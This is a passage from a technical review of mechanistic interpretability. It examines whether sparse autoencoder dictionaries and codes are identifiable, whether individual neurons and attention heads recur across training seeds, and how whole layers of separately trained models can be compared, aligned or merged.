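for every sufficiently sparse z, so that no sparse code changes much in length when D turns it into an activation. If this holds with δ below 1 for all codes with up to 2k entries, then two activations at distance r have k-sparse codes at most r/√(1 − δ) apart. In the example, the difference between the two codes is (1, 1, −√2), which has length 2, but D turns it into zero. Checking the property in full is hopeless for an SAE, since there are about 10^170 ways to choose 80 vectors from 4,096.

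### When the dictionary itself is unique

If the dictionary is unknown, uniqueness can hold only up to order and scale, because we can always reorder the vectors, or double one and halve its entry in every code. For k = 1, Hillar and Sommer need one activation along each dictionary vector. Suppose another dictionary also describes each of these activations with one entry. Then every vector in the first dictionary is a multiple of some vector in the second. No two vectors in the first can be multiples of the same vector in the second, since they would be parallel, so the two dictionaries match up to order and scale.

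For larger k, recovery requires features to occur in varied combinations. Suppose k = 2, activations with "cat" and "red" fill one plane, and activations with "cat" and "large" fill another. If any four feature vectors are linearly independent, the two planes meet only along the line for "cat", so the data determine that line. If every cat in the data were red, the data would determine only the plane, and many other pairs of vectors in it would fit the data equally well.

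Hillar and Sommer prove this for any k, assuming exactly k-sparse codes and a true dictionary in which every 2k vectors are independent. They place no such condition on the competing dictionary. With k + 1 random activations for every possible set of k features, the dictionary and the codes are unique with probability 1. For 4,096 features and k = 40, that is about 10^98 activations, which may be far more than necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the guarantees to noisy data and shows that a polynomial number of distinct feature combinations can be enough. It also shows that researchers can still recover some or all of the true vectors if they overestimate the size of the dictionary, which matters for language models because nobody knows how many features they have.

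### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

An SAE's encoder produces a code in one pass rather than searching for the sparsest one, so two SAEs with the same dictionary can give different codes for the same activation. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary of k perpendicular vectors and two extra vectors in the plane spanned by the last two of them. A code can use either pair to describe any point in that plane, as in the worked example. Whatever encoder an SAE with this dictionary has, another continuous encoder gives equally accurate reconstructions but makes different latents active on some inputs.

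The theorem shows that comparing dictionaries alone is not enough. It doesn't support Nelson and colleagues' conclusion that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. It concerns a single artificial dictionary, whose vectors all lie in a k-dimensional space, and it doesn't predict which dictionary training will find. The alternative encoder may also need negative activations, which ordinary SAEs don't allow.

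The positive result relaxes the restricted isometry property so that it covers only combinations of latents that occur. For any two activations, the relaxed property requires the inequality above only for codes whose latents are all active on at least one of the two. The theorem considers two SAEs that both meet this condition at level δ and reconstruct every activation to within ε. It assumes that, for each latent, there are two activations that share this active latent and no other, and that activations with the same k active latents vary in all k directions. Under these assumptions, one signed permutation aligns both the dictionaries and the codes, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does. The proof resembles the argument about cats. It matches the k-dimensional patches of one SAE to those of the other and then intersects patches to isolate single vectors.

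After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and found that their assumption about variation was too weak. They fixed it by requiring the codes to fill some volume. The computer has checked the matching argument, but not the step that derives that argument's starting conditions from the new assumption.

The theorem requires far smaller errors than SAEs achieve. With k = 40, its explicit bound allows an error of less than 1% of the activation's length, even if the latents are perpendicular. In the experiments below, an ordinary SAE trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, so its typical error was about 41% of the length. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these SAEs are identifiable, though it may suggest useful changes to SAEs.

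### The identifiable SAE and its results

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE. The first, called AbsTopK, allows negative activations and keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. Ordinary SAEs often use one latent for a direction and another for its opposite, which gives the dictionary a coherence close to 1.

They also added a penalty on overlap between latents. For each activation, it takes the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs, adds up each one's squared cosines with the others, and averages the totals. The penalty is zero when these latents are all perpendicular. The SAE with both changes is called the identifiable SAE, or iSAE. Another version, iSAE-ME, also has a multi-step encoder, which revises the code five times instead of computing it once. This adds 10–15% to the training time.

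They trained each type several times with different seeds, using 4,096 latents and k = 40. They matched the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, then measured the average cosine between matched dictionary vectors and the code overlap, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The synthetic activations in the table come from a known random dictionary, and the real ones come from layer 12 of Pythia-160M.

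| Data | SAE | Mean squared error | Code overlap | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
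| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME recovered almost identical dictionaries and codes in every run. But the comparison with TopK is somewhat unfair, because the synthetic codes contain negative entries, so TopK would need two latents for each true vector and had only one.

On Pythia-160M, no variant beat TopK on both reconstruction and code overlap. TopK had an overlap of 0.398, which means that two runs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents. AbsTopK runs shared about 31 but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. iSAE-ME had the best reconstruction but the lowest code overlap. On activations from DINOv2, an image transformer, iSAE had a code overlap of 0.585 compared with 0.519 for TopK, but its reconstruction error was again larger.

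As intended, adding the penalty to AbsTopK on Pythia-160M reduced the measure of overlap between the dictionary's latents from 0.183 to 0.114. Random vectors in 768 dimensions would score about 0.103, so the competing latents were nearly as close to perpendicular as random ones. Even so, the overlap between the SAEs' own codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526.

To separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the encoder, Nelson and colleagues replaced each encoder with a greedy search, which adds one latent at a time. On the synthetic data, the search raised the code overlap for AbsTopK from 0.487 to 0.914, so the one-pass encoder had been keeping the overlap low. On Pythia-160M, the search lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398, although the dictionaries were fairly similar across runs. The penalty raised the search's overlap to 0.472. The Pythia results are the best evidence in the experiments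 that real SAE dictionaries can be similar from run to run and still leave the codes undetermined.

More agreement between runs did not make the latents clearly more useful. On a test of how well single latents detect known concepts, all four types scored between 0.906 and 0.909. On a test that switches latents off to remove misleading correlations from a classifier, TopK scored 0.381 and iSAE 0.348.

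### Recovering the true features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an SAE recovers the features that the network uses. They assume that features are non-negative and independent, that each is zero with probability S, and that an activation is a linear mixture of them. Their SAE has no biases and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding.

In one of their examples, three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right vectors then assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third looks absent. Because the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, the mistake can't be detected from the training loss.

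As S approaches 1, two features are almost never active together and this problem disappears. Cui and colleagues prove that the true vectors are then an optimal solution, and the only one if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. But with 4,096 features, each must be active on less than one input in 4,096 for the average number active at once to fall below one. That is much sparser than the forty active features per input that we assume when we train an SAE with k = 40.

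The proof also requires that no two feature vectors have a positive cosine. At most twice as many vectors as dimensions can satisfy this condition, so a 768-dimensional space allows at most 1,536. Even the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy model violates the condition, because neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.31.

A theorem about the best solution also doesn't show that training will find it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* with an algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often that latent is active. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the features if the data follow their model and meet certain further conditions. In the model, each activation is a sum of a few unknown feature vectors, each multiplied by an unknown non-negative strength, and there can be more features than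 dimensions. Their experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters used an improved variant of the algorithm, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

They use non-negative strengths because the opposite of a feature would often be a completely different or contradictory concept. AbsTopK instead treats a direction and its opposite as one latent. If a model uses the two directions for unrelated concepts, AbsTopK may produce more consistent latents that each have two meanings.

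### Whether real activations fit the assumptions

The assumption that features are independent is the easiest to drop. Cui and colleagues' theorem requires it, but the classical results and the theorem behind the iSAE do not. Sparse coding can therefore separate correlated concepts, such as the cats and cars that principal component analysis mixed, as long as some photographs contain only one of them.

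Exact sparsity is more doubtful. If activations were sums of 40 vectors from a dictionary of 4,096, a good SAE should be able to reconstruct them almost perfectly, as iSAE-ME did on the synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, the same method left a mean squared error of 0.148. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation difficulties and add that the SAEs may be too small. The experiments don't rule out a third explanation, that the activations aren't exactly sparse in any dictionary of manageable size.

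A feature might also have more than one dimension. Suppose a network stores the hour of the day as a point on a circle. Three dictionary vectors spaced 120 degrees apart can describe every point on the circle with two non-negative entries, and so can any rotation of those vectors. The data therefore determine the plane and the circle, but not a direction for "morning". This example violates Nelson and colleagues' assumption about variation, because two latents describe a position that can vary in only one way. They note that the assumption fails when k latents describe fewer than k degrees of freedom, but they regard this case as pathological.

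Hierarchy is probably the most common violation, because so many concepts are special cases of others. Every poodle is a dog, so any two activations with "poodle" active also share "dog". No pair shares "poodle" alone, as the theorem requires. (A latent that is active on every input would cause the same problem for all the others.)

Suppose "dog" is the vector (1, 0) and "poodle" adds (0, 1), so that poodles have the activation (1, 1). The true code for a poodle has two active entries, but a dictionary with (1, 0) for other dogs and (1, 1)/√2 for poodles needs only one for any dog. A method that finds the sparsest codes will therefore return this second dictionary, which is also unique by the argument for k = 1. Every run would then learn a "dog" latent that is inactive on poodles.

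## Retraining experiments: whether individual neurons and attention heads recur

The proofs describe which solutions fit the data equally well, but not which of them training reaches. Researchers can investigate this by training the same architecture several times with different random seeds and looking for matching neurons and attention heads.

### The first experiments, on image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. For each unit (a filter that scans the whole image) in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations were most similar.

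Some units had partners with correlations near 1, while for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. The share of units without a partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units to cover the same subject. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one matching pairs one of the six with an unrelated unit.

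Li and colleagues then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, using 4.7 units on average instead of all 96 raised the prediction error from 0.170 to 0.235. In the second layer, using 2.5 units instead of all 256 raised it only from 0.372 to 0.392. Under the heaviest penalties, the error was about 0.5. So some units in these layers recur individually and others only as part of a small group. In the later layers, predictions were poor even with all the units, and they couldn't tell whether the representations really differed or the fitting had failed.

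### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same design to language models. They compared five copies of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, and repeated the comparison for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, subtracted the random-mixture baseline, and averaged the result over the four other copies. They call a neuron universal if this excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists.

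The baseline matters because a high correlation can come from a pattern that a whole layer shares. Suppose most neurons in a layer are more active near the start of a text. Two neurons from different runs might then correlate at 0.7 even if they have nothing else in common. A random mixture of the second run's neurons would follow the same trend and might reach 0.6, so the excess would be only 0.1. Now suppose both runs have a neuron that fires only after commas. These two neurons might correlate at 0.9, but a mixture of 4,096 neurons would dilute the comma signal and might reach only 0.2. The excess of 0.7 would be evidence that both runs learned a neuron specific to commas, as can happen if the neurons form a privileged basis.

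In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed the threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These universal neurons usually had a close match in every other copy, since their best correlation was on average only 0.105 lower in the least similar copy than in the most similar one. The matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Universal neurons have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, even though training penalises large weights. They also have strongly negative biases, so they are off most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, as a detector for one rare feature would. The inputs to most other neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) near 3, which are the values for a Gaussian distribution.

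Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automatic tests to sort the universal neurons into families. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. The most common family is unigram neurons, which fire on one word or part of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. They include neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other families respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation or plurals, and to topics such as places in Japan.

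### Roles found from the weights

The activation tests show what makes a neuron fire. To find what a neuron does when it fires, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied its output weights by the unembedding, which gives its approximate direct effect on the score of every token. Some late neurons raise the scores of one coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the scores of a coherent set, such as tokens with an opening parenthesis. Some divide the vocabulary in two, raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these types.

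In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress a set become much more common at the end. The same pattern appears in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues infer that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. Many neurons promote or suppress the same set, and together they may estimate more reliably whether the next token belongs to it.

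They also found a neuron in the last layer that has very large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the scores, because it writes in a direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Its output still makes the residual stream longer, so the final LayerNorm, which divides by that length, shrinks everything else. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first is 7.4 times as likely as the second. Halving the scores to 2 and 1 reduces that ratio to 2.7. When the experimenters fixed this neuron at high values, the model's predictions became less certain but their order hardly changed. But in some cases a higher activation made the predictions more certain, so this account may be incomplete.

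Another group of neurons can switch attention heads off by pushing a head's query towards the key of the first token, which carries no information about the text. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head copies from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average vector it copies from other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Removing such a neuron's contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output vector longer.

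Gurnee and colleagues present all of these roles as universal, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. They found the promoting and suppressing neurons in every copy. They tested the neurons that control certainty in only one copy of each GPT-2 size, and the neurons that switch off heads in only one copy of GPT-2 medium.

### When universal neurons appear and what removing them does

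Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. They measured correlations over 5 million tokens after 25%, 50% and 75% of training, and tried three thresholds for the excess correlation.

| Share of training completed | Universal at threshold 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
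| 75% | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

These shares aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, because Nandan and colleagues judged each pair of copies separately instead of averaging over four. They conclude that universal neurons appear early. Most had appeared by the first measurement, but that was taken a quarter of the way through training, so the study doesn't show when in that quarter they appeared.

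More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one measurement were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. The threshold may explain some of the turnover, since a neuron stops counting as universal if its excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

Nandan and colleagues then removed universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. If so, GPT-2 small would hardly need about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. They may instead have removed a smaller control group, but then the comparison depends on the group's size, which is unclear from their description. Universal neurons also have larger weights than others, so a fair control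 group would need to match them in number, layer and weight size. The experiment shows that universal neurons matter to the model, but it is weak evidence that they matter more than comparable neurons.

These counts all come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues explain that training several large models from different seeds is expensive. Their results for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters concern the overall pattern of weights, not matches between single neurons. They suggest that the share of universal neurons may fall as models grow, because it was lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. But the share in Pythia-160M was as low as in GPT-2 medium, even though Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so something other than size must also affect the share.

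### Why most neurons have no partner

Few neurons match across the copies, even though the copies have the same architecture and training data. This is partly because the threshold for a match is strict. Nandan and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share of universal neurons, but almost 89% of neurons still don't qualify.

Another explanation is that neurons mix features and that chance decides which features share a neuron. Superposition would produce such mixtures when there are more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed that mixtures can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature, and called this incidental polysemanticity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations can then keep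 them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) adds that a constant fraction of these collisions produce polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features.

Features could often collide by landing on the same neuron. If each of 1,000 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, only about 37% of the features would have a neuron to themselves. With 10,000 neurons, about 10% of the features would still share.

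Mixing of this kind quickly eliminates matches. Suppose a neuron in the first run responds to features A and B, its best partner in the second run responds to A and C, and the three features are independent and vary equally. Their correlation is 0.5, and subtracting any positive baseline leaves an excess below the threshold, even though both neurons respond to A.

Some evidence suggests that starting weights have this kind of influence. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), small networks that started with negative biases developed neurons about as specialised as those in the best network trained with a sparsity penalty, and reached a lower loss. The universal neurons in GPT-2 also have strongly negative biases, though this is only a correlation. A direct test would be to train several copies of GPT-2 that start with negative biases and count the matching neurons.

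The near-Gaussian inputs of the unmatched neurons also fit the idea that these neurons respond to mixtures of features, since a sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian. They fit less well with incidental polysemanticity. In the calculation above, most neurons with any features have only one or two, and a neuron that responds to two rare features would still be silent most of the time and occasionally fire strongly. Near-Gaussian inputs suggest mixtures of many features, or of features that are active much of the time. Superposition could produce such mixtures, and so could features along axes that don't line up with the neurons.

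*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) offers a different kind of evidence for mixing in GPT-2. For each class in a dataset, it selects the 30% of neurons with the highest activations. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlap by more than 60%. But two random sets of this size would overlap by 30% on average, and all the texts are English film reviews, so neurons that respond to English or to films would appear in both sets without being polysemantic.

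A third explanation is that one run may spread a feature over several neurons while another keeps it in one. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes how this happens when the directions of features aren't at right angles. Spreading prevents a match only if the neurons also respond to other things. If the second run has six neurons that all fire after commas and at no other time, each of them is a good match for the first run's comma neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the token marking the start of a text.

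To test whether one neuron's feature is spread over several neurons in another run, researchers can try to predict that neuron from a few neurons in the other run. Li and colleagues did this in image networks and found that a few neurons were often enough in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues matched only single neurons, so their results can't distinguish features that are spread over several neurons from features that the other run lacks.

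### Matching activations and matching meaning

Two neurons can be highly correlated and still differ on rare inputs. Suppose a neuron in one run fires on 1% of tokens, all of them after commas. The matching neuron in another run fires just as strongly on those tokens, and also on tokens from a rare programming language, which make up one token in 100,000. Their correlation is about 0.9995, yet the second neuron has two meanings. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the near-duplicates within a single trained model. Few of those neurons have nearly the same weights, so they may agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

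Two neurons can also fire on the same tokens for different reasons. In a corpus where accented letters appear almost only in French text, a neuron that detects accents and a neuron that detects French would correlate strongly, and we could distinguish them only by testing them on accented Spanish or unaccented French. The correlation also does not take into account the output weights, so two matched neurons could have opposite effects on the prediction.

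Neurons can match across the five copies because the copies share a training setup. For example, a unigram neuron responds to one token, and all five copies use the same tokenizer. Many of these neurons might not exist with a different tokenizer. Similarly, repeated fits of a straight line to a curve agree because they all have the same limitation.

Gurnee and colleagues compared models of one architecture trained from different random seeds because they considered this the most favourable case for finding matches, and expected less agreement between models that differ in more ways. A low share of matches in this case is therefore strong evidence that most neurons don't correspond to units in other models. An unmatched neuron may still have a meaning within its own network.

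### Attention heads

Because the order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary, a statement about "head 6 of layer 1" describes only one training run, even if every run has some head with the same function. Heads are in one respect easier to compare across runs than neurons, because their attention patterns on the same text cover the same tokens, and the symmetries of the weights can reorder the heads but leave each head's pattern unchanged.

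Induction heads, the best-known kind of attention head, continue repeated text. After "the cat … the", an induction head attends to the earlier "cat" and raises the score of "cat" as the next token. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that attends from each token to the one before it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) summarises earlier work that found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths.

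Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four training runs of a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Different runs used different heads for induction. To compare the whole models, they slightly perturbed the weights of each head and measured how the model's overall loss and its loss on particular tokens changed together. In plots of these measurements, the same kinds of token, such as word endings and repeated text, clustered in similar places in all four runs. The resemblance is partly a visual judgment, and the model has only 3 million parameters.

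Trott tested the simpler heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. In almost all the models, the strongest such head developed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. It developed slightly earlier and more strongly in larger models. Its position varied more, and in the smallest, six-layer model it appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others.

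Training curves from two seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves from models of different sizes averaged 0.95. Any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will be strongly correlated, so the shared timing is more informative than the correlations. Trott points out that he measured where the heads attend, not whether the model uses them for its predictions.

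Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, comparing heads without choosing a kind in advance. They trained about 1,200 GPT-like models in 26 configurations, with 50 copies of each configuration that had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 copies of each that had 12. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy, measured by cosine similarity over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the similarity of its best match, averaged over all the other copies.

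Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the values only slightly. Li and colleagues found a similar dip in the middle layers of image networks, although they studied different units and used different measures.

Bali and colleagues used no random baseline, which makes the high values hard to interpret. Suppose two heads each give 80% of their attention to the first token, and one gives the remaining 20% to the previous token while the other gives it to the last verb. Their patterns have a cosine similarity of about 0.94, although they match only on the first token. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more than heads in the middle layers do. A head in those layers may therefore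 have a good match simply because many of the candidates are alike. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of this fall comes from the measure itself, because the first token can attend only to itself. Every head therefore has the same pattern at that position, which makes up a larger share of a short prompt.

Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without MLPs. It barely changed the quality of the predictions. Bali and colleagues attribute the gain to limiting the size of the weights, since layers with larger query weights were less stable. But smaller query and key weights also make attention more even, and more even patterns look more alike, so higher stability need not mean that the heads match better in function.

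Within each layer, Bali and colleagues also compared a head's stability with how much the predictions worsened when they removed it. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative in later layers. If this trend is real, the more important heads in later layers tend to be somewhat harder to find again in another run.

Attention patterns also show only which positions a head attends to. The information it copies from those positions depends on its OV product, which this comparison leaves out, so two heads with identical patterns could add entirely different information to the residual stream.

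## Retraining experiments: whether whole layers can be aligned or exchanged between models

Most neurons have no close match in a second training run, but two layers can carry the same information even if none of their units correspond. For example, if one run's residual stream is a rotated copy of another's, comparing them coordinate by coordinate will show nothing in common. Researchers look for this kind of agreement by computing similarity scores, fitting maps between activations, and averaging the two networks' weights.

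### Similarity scores

Suppose we run the same n inputs through two networks and record one layer of each. Let X and Y be the matrices with one input's activations in each row, after we subtract each column's mean. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 0 if no coordinate of X correlates with any coordinate of Y, and 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling. Other linear maps lower it. For example, let four inputs lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), in the first network. If the second network stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3, CKA falls to 0.78, although both layers hold exactly the same information.

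Nearest-neighbour overlap compares which inputs lie close together. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, write it as

overlap = average over inputs i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs whose activations are closest to those of input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) is the same set for the second. The distances themselves don't matter. If three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one network and at 0, 1 and 100 in the other, each input has the same nearest neighbour in both, and the overlap for k = 1 is perfect.

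These scores rank pairs of layers by similarity, but even a CKA of 0.9 can't be used to find which direction in the second network corresponds to a particular direction in the first.

### Maps between activations

A fitted map provides a translation. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖YR − X‖. If the singular value decomposition of YᵀX is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, the exact solution is R = UVᵀ.

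Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The experimenter takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small map, usually linear, between them. If the combined network predicts nearly as well as B, the map has converted A's activations into a form that B's later layers can use.

Procrustes and stitching can disagree because Procrustes gives most weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, while stitching gives most weight to directions that affect the output. A good Procrustes fit could therefore miss a direction with little variance but a large effect on the output. In stitching, the map is trained on the task and may learn part of it. Repeating the stitching experiment with untrained early layers would show how much the map and the later layers can achieve without A's training.

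### Averaging the weights

The strictest of these tests is to average the networks' weights. Suppose two networks compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the first, neuron 1 has an input weight of 1 and neuron 2 has −1, and in the second the order is reversed. Averaging the weights gives both neurons an input weight of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. If we first swap the second network's neurons, the two networks have identical weights, and their average still computes |x|.

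Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, measure success by the loss barrier. For models with weights θ_A and θ_B and loss L, this is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

Two models with similar losses and a barrier of about zero are linearly mode connected, which means every mixture of their weights works about as well as the models themselves.

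Theus and colleagues aligned pairs of transformers using changes that preserve each model's outputs. They applied a single rotation to the whole residual stream and reordered the neurons and heads within each layer. They also allowed a head to be split into weighted copies. To compare heads, they used the QK and OV products, which don't depend on the arbitrary choice of basis inside each head.

Weight matching aligns the two models by finding the changes that bring their weights closest together, without using any data. Learned matching starts from that solution. At each step, it mixes the aligned models with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, computes the mixture's loss on a batch of training data, and adjusts the alignment to lower that loss. The table gives the barriers for small vision transformers trained on two image datasets and for a pair of six-layer GPT-2 models trained on books.

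| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The vision models became fully connected, but the language models still had a loss barrier of 0.41, which multiplies perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 1.5.

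The last two rows suggest, but don't establish, that single coordinates of the residual stream don't have the same roles in every run. If they did, reordering them should have been enough, but rotation did much better. Some of rotation's advantage may come from its flexibility, since a rotation of 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters. The reorderings also didn't include sign changes, although the basis that Adam could favour is fixed only up to order and sign.

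Learned matching left the pairing of neurons and heads essentially unchanged and mainly improved the rotation. This doesn't show that the paired neurons have the same meaning, because the barrier measures only the mixture's loss.

### From small models to billions of parameters

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to public models. They added the invertible matrices inside each attention head and a uniform scaling of the residual stream, and they trained transformations for both models instead of one. They prove that a single transformation can always replace the two, so transforming both models adds no new alignments. They therefore attribute the improvement from transforming both to easier optimisation.

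For Pythia-160M, the barrier fell from 6.28 without alignment to 0.39 with the earlier learned matching and 0.18 with Li and Shen's method. For Pythia-6.9B it fell from 3.74 to 0.18, and for OLMo-7B from 8.10 to 1.53. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization also matter.

In each Pythia pair, one model learned from the original text collection and the other from a version without duplicates, so these are not comparisons between random seeds. Aligning models despite this difference would be stronger evidence of agreement than aligning two seeds, but the way Li and Shen trained the alignment weakens the result. They trained it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on its test set. In Pythia-6.9B, the stream's rotation and the value-output matrices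 alone have about 25 million free parameters per model, enough to adapt the mixture to Wikipedia.

The perplexities suggest that this happened. The two original 6.9B models scored 13.2 and 13.0. With alignment, a nine-to-one mixture of them scored 9.7, much better than either model, and an equal mixture scored 15.7. Without alignment, the nine-to-one mixture scored 16.2. Changes that preserve a model's outputs can't improve it, so the gain must come from fitting the mixture to the text. Measured against the adapted nine-to-one mixture rather than the original models, the equal mixture has an excess loss of 0.48 instead of 0.18.

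Merging also lowers accuracy on other tasks. On a set of science questions, Pythia-1B answered 83.9% correctly, the unaligned mixture 35.5% and the aligned mixture 64.4%. On grade-school questions from another test, the figures were 56.7%, 29.1% and 37.2%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't imply that the merged model keeps its abilities.

Weight matching alone lowered the barrier of Pythia-160M only to 6.04 and raised that of Pythia-410M from 4.99 to 5.65. Li and Shen still kept its pairing of neurons and heads, which stayed the same even when it was allowed to change during training. A useful control would train the alignment from a random pairing. If it reached an equally low barrier, the pairing of neurons would contribute nothing to the result.

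### Rotations between nine copies of Pythia-70m

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine public copies of Pythia-70m that differ by seed. The paper is a single-author preprint with no known replication. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions. McCann trained an SAE on the first copy's activations, applied it to the other copies' activations, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean.

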